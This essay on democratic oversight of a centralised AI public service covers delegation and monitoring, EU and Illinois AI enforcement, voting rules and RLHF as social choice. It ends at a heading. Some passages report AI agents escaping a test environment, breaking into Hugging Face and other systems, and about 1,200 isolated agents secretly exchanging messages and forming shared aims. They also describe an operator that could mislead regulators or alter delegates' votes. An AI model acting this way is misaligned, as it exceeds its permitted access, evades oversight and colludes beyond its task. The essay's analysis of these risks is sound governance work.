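Members of parliament cannot inspect 200,000 bookings a day, so they delegate the task to a specialised regulator. Political scientists who study delegation start from the premise that the body doing the work knows more about it than those who assigned it, and may have aims of its own. A legislature keeps control only if it can observe what its delegate does, judge whether the work was done well, punish failure and, as a last resort, replace the delegate. The regulator needs the same abilities to control the operator. Delegation therefore runs from voters to parliament, then to the regulator, then to the operator, and if any link fails, voters cannot influence the queue.

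**Observing.** Suppose the inspectorate has enough staff to examine 1,000 of the day's 200,000 bookings at random. A fault that affects one booking in 100 will appear in the sample about ten times a day, so inspectors will soon notice it. A fault that affects one in 100,000 harms two patients a day, and the sample has about a one per cent chance of including either of them. Over a year the inspectors would see three or four such cases among 365,000 files, and each would look like an ordinary mistake. Random checks could therefore expose a bias against remote districts, but would probably miss a minister who delayed a few critics' bookings.

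Legislatures often rely on complaints instead. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared routine inspection to police patrols and complaints to fire alarms, and argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms because other people do the watching. But complaints work only if the people harmed know that something is wrong. A critic whose wait for a scan is extended from two weeks to six has no way of knowing that it was extended.

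The speed of AI systems makes them even harder to observe. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs, which no regulator could have done without the company's records, and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

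In November, Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology at the European Commission, told journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but did not have complete information, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that AI companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

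To decide whether the queue is fair, the inspectorate must know how long patients would have waited under a different rule. The operator holds the records and the model needed to work that out, so the inspectorate may have to accept the operator's answer. The operator could mislead it, much as Volkswagen misled regulators by selling diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions only during the test. Independent researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, but there may be no similar independent check on an AI system if every measurement has to pass through the operator's own computers.

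A fine deters a company but would do little to deter a ministry that runs the service itself, because one part of the government would be paying another. Suspending the service would mainly hurt the patients who depend on it. A government that drew much of its revenue from taxes on AI would also lose income whenever its regulator restrained the industry, so the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could weaken regulation as well as elections.

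Parliament can quickly dismiss the head of the inspectorate, but the new head would face the same operator with the same records. Parliament can replace the operator only if somebody else can run the system. After ten years of centralisation, the only people with the experience to do that might work for the operator.

National borders affect all four steps. If the appointments service runs on computers in another country, the inspectorate cannot enter the building or seize the records without that country's help. It can threaten to close its own market to the service, but that threat carries far more weight from a large economy than from a small one. The operator's home government may also retaliate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that European action against the two companies could worsen relations with the United States, whose president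 has accused the European Union (EU) of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### What the European Commission can do, and has done

Unlike developers' voluntary commitments, the EU's AI Act binds companies by law. Its obligations for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, through its AI Office.

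*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The AI Office can demand documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access, including to source code. Finally, it can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that could exceed €9 billion.

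On paper, the AI Office can observe, judge and punish a developer, and can remove its product from the European market. It also has channels through which others can alert it to problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced one for complaints, another for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and a third for businesses that build on somebody else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

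The AI Office has so far used only its power to ask for information:

- **August:** It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the number of companies that have received requests at more than 30.
- **October:** OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, attributes this account to Euronews and had not verified it independently.
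- **November:** The office asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which of them took place in Europe, according to ECO.
- **December:** The Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which it might open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. A spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

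By early December, five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had announced no breach and no fine. This is partly because it had no enforcement powers in July. It also seems to wait before fining companies. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, it opened cases against large platforms within months of the law taking effect but fined none of them in the first year. Christoph thinks the early cases still made companies take the law more seriously. Careful procedure protects companies from arbitrary punishment, but an operator that updated its model every month would have changed it five times while the Commission decided whether to open a case.

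The Commission and some lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The law exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official accepted this exemption but argued that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the escapes instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The outcome matters particularly for centralised AI because a controller might keep its most capable system for its own use, and a law that applies mainly to products on sale would then constrain that system least.

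The AI Office is also small for its task. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the whole office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027 in the AI safety and compliance units, which together employed 71 people in mid-2026 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 2026). The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

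The Commission can move quickly when the harm is specific and easy to recognise. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect. That same day, the Commission used its powers over online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An unfair delay in a national queue would be harder to act on, because officials would first have to establish that it had occurred. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which could include software for ranking patients, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

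### Illinois and its auditors

American states have gone ahead without a comparable federal law. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after California and New York passed similar laws in 2025. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties fall on developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Unlike the disputed parts of the European law, this duty expressly includes risks from models a developer uses only internally.

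Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year. New York requires only one, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Annual audits could help with the problem of borrowed analysis, because someone other than the developer would examine the evidence. However, the auditors check whether a developer has followed its own framework. The law sets the subjects the framework must cover, but the developer largely decides what level of risk is acceptable and how to test for it. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had followed a weak framework.

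TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, raised a related objection in the legislature, saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They may want oversight, or they may have judged that the requirements would burden them little, and it is not possible to tell which from the vote alone.

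| | European Commission | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Can demand documents and access to models | Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Judging | AI Office staff, with help from independent experts | Private auditors, using the developer's own framework |
| Punishing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; can order a model's withdrawal | Civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation |
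| Position in December 2026 | Requests for information; no announced fine | No audits until 2028; ban on false statements begins in January 2027 |

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion in Europe, but no more than $3 million for a single violation in Illinois. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek the state's penalty, because the law gives private citizens no right to sue. Most of the law's duties, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, take effect in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

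A single state can still have influence beyond its borders. Illinois, California and New York have about a fifth of the American population but, legislators estimate, about 40 per cent of the country's AI market. Developers may find it simpler to follow these states' rules everywhere than to run a separate system for them. That influence depends on how much a developer wants to sell there, and it would disappear if a federal law overrode the states.

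### What governments still control

Elected governments have powers that no AI operator can match today. Police can enter data centres, and governments can cut off their electricity. Courts can freeze a company's bank accounts and order its managers to appear. If an operator ignores a fine, the government may post soldiers at its building. Centralisation makes these powers easier to use, because one operator is far easier to find than the thousands of people who might hold copies of an open model.

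Governments can also use AI to supervise AI. With its own system, the inspectorate could check all 200,000 bookings every day instead of 1,000. It could recalculate the queue under different rules, and notice that the few patients with unexplained delays had all criticised the minister. This would remove much of the advantage that speed gives the operator. The inspectorate would need complete records, enough computing power and a model that the operator had neither built nor altered, since a copy of the operator's model might have the same faults. It would also need staff who could tell whether their own system was right, and it is disputed whether people can judge a system far more capable than they are.

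These powers put a government in a strong position against a private operator if it is willing to use them. A government that feared falling behind a rival country might hesitate to restrain its best AI system. The powers protect people less when the government itself controls the system. If the health ministry runs the queue and abuses it, the same government also controls the police and the electricity supply. Patients then depend on judges to rule against the ministry and on officials to carry out the ruling, and judges and officials are among the people Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace.

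The change they describe is gradual, which leaves time to respond. They propose tracking it with measures such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. Norway had the advantage of settling how its people would control the state decades before the oil money arrived. For a national appointments service, the equivalent would be deciding who may change the queue, and who can overrule them, while the ministry still needs its receptionists.

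## Who should have a say, and what should be left to individuals?

A country could hold a referendum on who may change the appointments queue, but someone would first have to decide who should get a vote. Holding another referendum to decide that would raise the same question again. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

### Why a vote cannot choose its own voters

The political theorist Frederick Whelan named the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the group that decides, in 1983 and argued that democratic theory could not solve it. Song (2012) explains in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that Whelan saw democracy as a way for a group to make decisions, so the group has to exist first. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had concluded in 1942 that each people must simply define itself, even if it excludes women or religious dissenters. The political theorist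 Robert Dahl replied that, by that standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote.

Song answers Whelan by arguing that democracy is more than a procedure. People value it because it treats them as equals, and that value can help decide who gets to vote. It would rule out a referendum on the queue in which only men could vote, even if officials counted every ballot correctly, but it would still allow several different electorates.

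| Who votes | Who would have no vote on the appointments service | Who might have a vote for a weak reason |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | A foreign nurse who has lived in the country for twenty years | A citizen who emigrated long ago and will not return |
| Users | The daughter who loses pay over her father's appointments; people too ill to register | A tourist who once booked a doctor |
| Owners | Patients without shares, if a company owns the service | An investor abroad who will never need a doctor there |
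| Everyone affected | Nobody, in principle | People whose lives the service barely touches |

Giving a say to everyone affected seems the fairest test, because it includes people who have never heard of the service. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) gives the example of a city deciding whether to approve an AI data centre. Officials, technology companies, scientists and environmental advocates decide or advise, but the decision may also affect nearby communities with nobody to represent them. The appointments service needs a data centre too, and people in the next village may care about the land and electricity it uses even if they never book a doctor through the service.

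However, it is hard to know where to stop. If the service recruits doctors from abroad, it affects patients in the countries those doctors leave. Some theorists accept that almost everyone in the world would then deserve a vote. The electorate would also change with every decision, since new rules for children's clinics and for cancer scans affect different people. Song objects that such an electorate would be too large and unstable for its members to have equal influence or feel much concern for one another. She would draw the boundary at the state's borders, partly because representatives then know whom they answer to.

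A general-purpose model with users on every continent has no obvious territory, unlike a national health service. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public for such a model keeps changing as people find new uses for it.

*Who Should Decide?* (2024) suggests that no single principle could settle who should have a say. Rejected suitors may care deeply about whom somebody marries, and job applicants about who gets the job, but neither should have a vote. On this view, who should decide depends on what a practice is for. Patients might reasonably vote on how an appointments service ranks urgent cases, but the queue would be pointless if each patient could vote on her own place in it.

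Some outsiders need protection more than a vote. For example, a ban on recruiting doctors from countries with severe shortages would help patients there without giving them a vote. Cohen and Suzor also want people outside the decision-making body to be able to challenge its decisions, such as through courts or an ombudsman. To do so, they need to be able to organise, appeal to someone independent of the operator, and get information from sources other than the operator.

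### Should a larger stake bring a larger vote?

Equal votes can allow people with little at stake to outvote those with a great deal to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that power be proportional to people's stakes. They define a stake as how much a decision affects someone's chance of living a flourishing life, so feeling strongly about a decision does not by itself give someone a stake in it.

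Suppose three towns each have a night clinic, and all three vote on whether to keep each one. Keeping its own clinic is worth 10 points to a town, and closing another town's clinic would save it 1 point. With equal votes, every clinic closes by two votes to one, and each town loses 10 points and gains 2. If votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, every clinic stays open by 10 to 2. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) uses a similar example to argue that weighting gives people more control over their own lives.

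Supporters of weighting disagree about how to set the weights. Angell and Huseby would set each person's weight separately for every decision. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. That keeps people equal overall, but a woman whose chronic illness gives her a stake in forty decisions would have less voting power for each one than someone with a stake in only a few. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give extra weight to people who are worse off.

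One objection is that rich people would gain more votes because they have more property at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that large sums of money do not necessarily mean strong interests. A billionaire might lose a fortune on a cancelled project and still have less at stake than a few poor people who would lose a place central to their way of life. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

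Somebody also has to measure the stakes. In the appointments service, the best evidence would be in the health records the operator holds, so the operator could change the result of a vote by changing its estimates. Equal votes are cruder but much harder to manipulate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept them where stakes are roughly equal, as in general elections. They also point out that letting the people of an area decide its affairs is a rough way of matching power to stakes.

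Small children and people with advanced dementia have large stakes in a health service but cannot vote on it. Future patients cannot vote either, although they will live with the system others build. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent future generations, but doesn't give details. A proxy needs some power and protection from dismissal. Wales has a commissioner for future generations who can make recommendations to public bodies but cannot overrule them. Hungary's parliament elected a similar commissioner in 2008, but in 2012 the office became a deputy's post inside a larger one.

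### Which decisions are there to share?

Once a community has settled who its members are, it needs to know what they can decide. Bachmann and colleagues suggest how the public could take part at each stage of an AI system's development.

Stakeholders could vote for or against building the system, or approve it on conditions. For the appointments service, they might require that it judge urgency almost as accurately in remote districts as in cities. Bachmann and colleagues want people to agree on such thresholds before development begins, and to decide afterwards whether the finished system meets them. They also want separate approval for each use, so the ministry could not use a model approved for booking appointments to look for benefit fraud.

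European law already gives individuals some control over their own data. A collective decision could go further and settle which kinds of record the service may learn from. For instance, patients might agree to exclude psychotherapy notes, even if that made the service slightly less accurate.

If developers train the service on old cases, somebody has to label each case as urgent or not, and doctors will sometimes disagree. Developers can take the majority's answer, or preserve the disagreement by recording, for example, that three doctors out of five called the case urgent. Stakeholders might also want a say in who does the labelling.

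**Architecture.** A model's internal design affects its energy use and how far anyone can explain its decisions. But few patients have views on the design, and developers can easily dismiss those who do by saying their wishes are technically impossible. Engineers could shortlist workable designs for the public to choose from, or the public could only rule out designs it found unacceptable.

**Objectives and behaviour.** The public could help set the balance between speed and fairness, and choose the values in the model's constitution. People cannot vote on each of 200,000 bookings a day, so they have to agree in advance on general principles and on the sources of information that the system may consult.

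Bachmann and colleagues offer this as a framework and have not tried it on a real system. They also leave open who the stakeholders are at each stage.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries and water, distinguished three kinds of rules that help to sort these decisions. Operational rules govern what people do from day to day. Collective-choice rules govern how a community makes and changes its operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who belongs to the community and how it sets its collective-choice rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) applies the same distinction to populations of AI agents.

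One of Ostrom's cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) was the Swiss village of Törbel, where villagers founded an association in 1483 to manage their common land. The founding agreement worked at the constitutional level. An operational rule from 1517 barred any villager from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The procedures members later used to change the grazing rules were collective-choice rules.

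In the appointments service, "see the sickest first" is an operational rule. Collective-choice rules set out how an assembly chooses data, labels, designs and objectives. Constitutional rules would cover who sits in the assembly, how much each vote counts, who can authorise a new use and which decisions stay with the districts. A ministry could let the assembly write every operational rule and still keep control by reserving the right to dissolve the assembly. Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide constitutional rules democratically too, perhaps through a council that takes expert advice.

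### How much authority has the controller given up?

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for measuring how much power a controller has transferred. They modelled it partly on the levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars. Applied to the rules of the queue, it looks like this:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| L0 | The ministry decides alone |
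| L1 | An assembly advises when the ministry asks, on questions that the ministry chooses |
| L2 | The assembly writes complete rules, which take effect unless the ministry uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto them |
| L3 | The assembly's rules bind the ministry, provided they are lawful and technically possible |
| L4 | Binding assemblies meet automatically under agreed conditions, such as before each new model |
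| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how assemblies meet, and they check one another |

L1 is public input, and collective control begins at L3. L2 could be close to public input or to collective control, depending on how easily the ministry can use its veto. L5 reaches what Ostrom called the constitutional level.

A controller can be at different levels for different decisions, so a single score would mean little. The ministry might be at L5 for the app's design but at L0 for the data. A higher level is also not always better. If an assembly is badly informed or easy to manipulate, making its decisions binding could do more harm than good. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and informed, whether the public trusts the process, and whether the controller can bind itself legally or technically. This last criterion matters because a ministry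 that announces L4 but can cancel it next year has given up less power than L4 implies.

### Who should decide local matters?

Even at L5, a national assembly could dictate the opening hours of every village clinic. The principle of subsidiarity guards against this by placing each decision at the lowest level able to make it well. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reach a similar conclusion by tying power to people's stakes in a decision. If outsiders have no stake in when the clinic opens, they should have no formal power over its hours. Likewise, individuals should control their own beliefs and bodies, because other people have little or no stake in them.

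The two arguments could lead to different conclusions once a very capable AI system exists. If the centre could plan every clinic's hours better than the villagers could, a principle based on ability would give it that decision and many others, while a principle based on stakes would leave the decision with the villagers. People who want decisions to stay local as technology improves therefore need a reason other than the centre's incompetence.

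Somebody must also decide when the centre has gone too far. In the EU, if national parliaments with a third of the votes object that a proposed law breaches subsidiarity, the European Commission must normally review the proposal, but may keep it. Parliaments have reached that threshold three times, and the Commission kept its proposal twice. If the centre is determined to press ahead, subsidiarity needs either a court that the centre will obey or local bodies with the staff and equipment to operate without the centre.

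One way to apply subsidiarity is to let districts write their own rules within common limits. The ministry could set a maximum wait for suspected cancer and forbid clinics from favouring donors, while one district reserved evening appointments for farm workers at harvest time. Theorists call a system with several independent decision-making centres polycentric. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a federal version in which people, states, businesses and AI systems check one another's power. It counts some AI systems as actors in society because of what they do, without claiming that they are persons. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy with established ways of dividing power.

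Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, suggests building a shared AI system from small, locally run AIs. A public library or historical society would run one for its own community, with a cap on its computing power and a charter that would expire unless the governing board renewed it. Stanger estimates that a first network of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. Her working examples, from Taiwan and Kentucky, are online public consultations, so they do not show that a network of local AIs would work.

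If the district's harvest rule is only a setting in the national service, the ministry can delete it overnight. A library with its own computers and a copy of an open-weight model could keep running the model, though it would gradually become outdated.

### What could individuals keep for themselves?

As a person uses an AI system over time, it builds up a personal context, such as past conversations and corrections, that makes it more useful to that person. Stanger wants people to be able to take this context to another provider, as they can take a telephone number to another network. The national service has no rival, but patients could still take their context to a local AI or a model on their own computer.

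A right to request a copy may fail during a dispute, when a patient needs it most, because the operator can delay or refuse. Portability would be safer if the service regularly sent each patient an up-to-date copy in a format other systems could read. The copy would still not include whatever the model had learned from her during training, because nobody can neatly separate that from the rest of its weights.

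Personal context is of little use without the computing power to run a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. A fixed amount could soon lose its value. If the total grew tenfold, a guarantee equal to a fifth of today's computing power would cover only a fiftieth. People who sold their share in hard times would also lose their independence. Even those who kept a share of the central system would depend on its operator, who could suspend it in an emergency or a dispute.

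Owning the hardware gives firmer protection. In May 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft announced a chip for personal computers that, according to Stanger, can run a model with 120 billion parameters. But she warns that running an AI agent on their own machine does not give owners control if the vendor still writes the agent's permissions and can revise them. Owners need to be able to refuse an update and keep an old version running.

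### Could an AI represent each person?

Personal AI delegates could give individuals a say in decisions that must be made centrally. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a direct democracy in which each person trains an AI on their political views, for example by writing essays, answering a questionnaire or naming a commentator they mostly agree with. The AI then votes as that person would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate, and the person can always overrule it. This might avoid both out-of-touch politicians and referendums on laws that few voters have time to read.

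Delegates could find agreements that a simple vote would miss. Suppose one group of patients badly wants evening appointments and cares little about where its clinics are, while another wants clinics near bus stops and is free all day. Their delegates could support each other's proposals, and both groups would get what mattered most to them. However, a delegate that predicts what its owner would think if they knew more may replace the owner's opinion with its own, and the owner can overrule it only if they notice.

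If all the delegates ran on the central system, they would not be independent of it or of one another. Törnberg notes that AI agents built on the same model can share its mistakes, so agreement among them may be little evidence that they are right. Suppose 1,001 delegates judge whether a new rule would lengthen waits, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will almost never be wrong, but if they always err together, it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

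The operator could also interfere deliberately. It could read the most that each delegate was willing to concede and use this in negotiations, or it could change votes. If 50.5 per cent of ten million delegates voted against a new queue rule, the operator could create a majority of about 50.5 per cent in favour by changing one in fifty of the opposing votes. The other forty-nine opponents in every fifty would see nothing wrong with their own delegate's vote.

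Delegates might depart from their owners' wishes even without the operator's help. Törnberg describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed shared aims beyond their assigned tasks. Delegates that negotiate with one another all day might also develop shared aims.

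AI delegates would be more independent if people ran different models on their own computers and published which model each delegate used. But if the best models existed only at the centre, these delegates would be less capable and might bargain poorly against the central system. Independent computers would keep the delegates running if the operator cut them off, but a ministry could still ignore their votes unless those votes were legally binding.

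### Project Cybersyn: local control with a time limit

In the early 1970s, Chile tried to build local freedom into a central computer system called Project Cybersyn. Salvador Allende's government was nationalising companies faster than it could find experienced people to manage them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help coordinate the nationalised companies. The historian Eden Medina gives the fullest account of the project in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

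Engineers studied how each factory worked and chose a few figures that would reveal trouble early, such as stocks of raw material, output, energy use and worker absences. The factories sent these figures to a central computer in Santiago by telex, a network for typed messages. The computer compared what a factory was doing with what it could do using its existing resources. A mill that could make 1,000 metres of cloth a day but made only 800 would score 0.8. Software then estimated whether a change in the score was random or the start of a trend.

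If the change looked serious, the alert went first to the factory's own managers, who had a limited time to solve the problem. If they failed, it passed to the committee for their sector, then to higher levels and eventually to the state development agency. Under this form of subsidiarity, the centre received a small selection of figures and was supposed to step in only when a factory's managers could not solve a problem themselves.

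The system never operated fully as planned. By May 1973 it included, at least in part, about a quarter of the nationalised companies. The telex network was most useful during a strike by lorry owners in October 1972, when officials used it to find supplies and lorries to move them. They relied much more on messages between people than on the central computer's analysis. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

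Scholars still disagree about how much freedom the design offered. Beer maintained that it gave factories as much autonomy as the wider economy could allow. Andrew Pickering is sympathetic to this view in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) and stresses that Beer wanted the levels to adapt to one another instead of passing orders down. Werner Ulrich argued in *A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason* (1981) that the design neglected who should set the system's purposes. Medina takes the commitment to autonomy seriously but found that workers had little part in practice, because the engineers dealt mainly with managers and technical staff.

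The factories' freedom also depended on the government choosing not to interfere. The figures reached the computer in Santiago before the deadline began, so a government that wanted tighter control could have shortened the deadline or ignored it. Critics warned of this at the time. Allende's government did not use the system in that way, but it had less than two years to do so.

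## How can conflicting wishes become one set of instructions?

Suppose the country has settled who sits in the assembly for its appointments service and what it may decide. The members still disagree about the queue, and the service can follow only one rule at a time. They need a social choice rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Social choice theory, the study of such procedures, grew out of arguments about voting in eighteenth-century France and now extends to the training of AI models.

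A simple majority vote works well for choosing between two policies, but problems start when there are three or more. With two, it treats all voters alike and both policies alike, and extra support can never make a policy lose.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose the assembly consists of three equal groups, which rank three policies as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
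|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Sickest first | Longest wait first | Remote districts first |
| Group 2 | Longest wait first | Remote districts first | Sickest first |
| Group 3 | Remote districts first | Sickest first | Longest wait first |

"Sickest first" beats "longest wait first" with the votes of groups 1 and 3. "Longest wait first" beats "remote districts first" with the votes of groups 1 and 2. But "remote districts first" beats "sickest first" with the votes of groups 2 and 3. Every member has a consistent ranking, yet whichever policy the assembly adopts, two-thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

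In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine individual rankings into a group ranking without trouble of this sort. He set conditions that look modest:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete group ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one policy to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two policies depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is the independence condition.
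- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences the group follows whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters.

The Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed, gives up the independence condition. With three policies, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Suppose three members of a committee of five rank "sickest first" above "longest wait first", the other two rank them the other way round, and all five put "remote districts first" last. "Sickest first" wins by eight points to seven. If the two losing members move "sickest first" to the bottom of their lists, it falls to six points and "longest wait first" wins with seven. The group's ranking of these two policies has flipped even though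 no member has changed their mind about which of them is better.

Those two members also got their way by misreporting what they wanted. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that this weakness is very hard to avoid. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, accepts any ranking from any voter, and allows at least three options to win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule must be a dictatorship.

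Neither theorem rules out good collective decisions. Arrow's conditions require a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but some sets cause no difficulty. If the assembly is choosing a maximum wait between two and twenty weeks, and each member likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycle. The median favourite beats every alternative, and nobody gains by lying. Arrow's theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, not rules that use how strongly people feel. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that somebody could gain by misreporting in some situation, but not that such situations are common or that voters would recognise them. It also does not apply to rules that use lotteries. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, criticise the classical approach for relying on worst-case guarantees that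 ignore the preferences found in real data.

### When a mild majority outvotes an intense minority

A ranking doesn't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 51 per cent of patients value policy A at 0.6 and policy B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 49 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. A majority vote picks A, whose average value is 0.51 × 0.6 = 0.306. B's average value is 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.745, about 2.4 times as high.

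Researchers call this kind of loss distortion. It is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value the rule delivers, in the worst case consistent with the information the rule receives. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Distortion has no upper limit for a majority vote between two policies. If the 51 per cent valued A at 0.001 and B at 0, they would still vote for A, but B would be about 960 times better on average.

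The calculation treats one person's 0.6 as comparable with another's. Many economists doubt that anyone can measure well-being on a common scale, so distortion is better suited to comparing rules in theory than to judging a real vote.

### Training on comparisons is already a vote

Developers of language models combine people's preferences whenever they train on human judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts these choices, and adjust the main model to produce high-scoring answers. The method treats disagreement between raters as random error around one correct judgement. That may be reasonable for arithmetic, but raters who disagree about who should see a doctor first may have different values.

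*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this training as a social choice rule. If developers had unlimited comparisons and could give every answer its own score, the reward model would rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In the committee of five, three members prefer "sickest first" to one rival and all five prefer it to the other, so its score is the average of 0.6 and 1, which is 0.8.

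This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrower majority strongly supports. That can encourage compromise, though critics say it also rewards blandness. Some developers first replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice. This step looks like routine data cleaning, but it changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

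The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. With only these two answers, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. Now add a clumsier wording of B that everybody ranks just below the original. A still scores 0.6, because it beats each version 60 per cent of the time. B now scores the average of 0.4 and 1, which is 0.7, and overtakes A. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but somebody then has to decide which answers count as similar.

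A reward model can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A, as Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024. Reward models have to judge answers nobody has rated, so they score all answers with a single set of parameters instead of scoring each one separately. The parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, and a unanimous judgement about a small difference can be outweighed by disputed judgements about large ones. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies this result to AI constitutions by treating each written principle as a voter. An answer could then earn a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. More flexible reward models did not remove the problem in the cases studied. Choosing the comparisons evenly did remove it for the simplest kind of model, under idealised conditions. These proofs show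 that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

### How much value can training lose?

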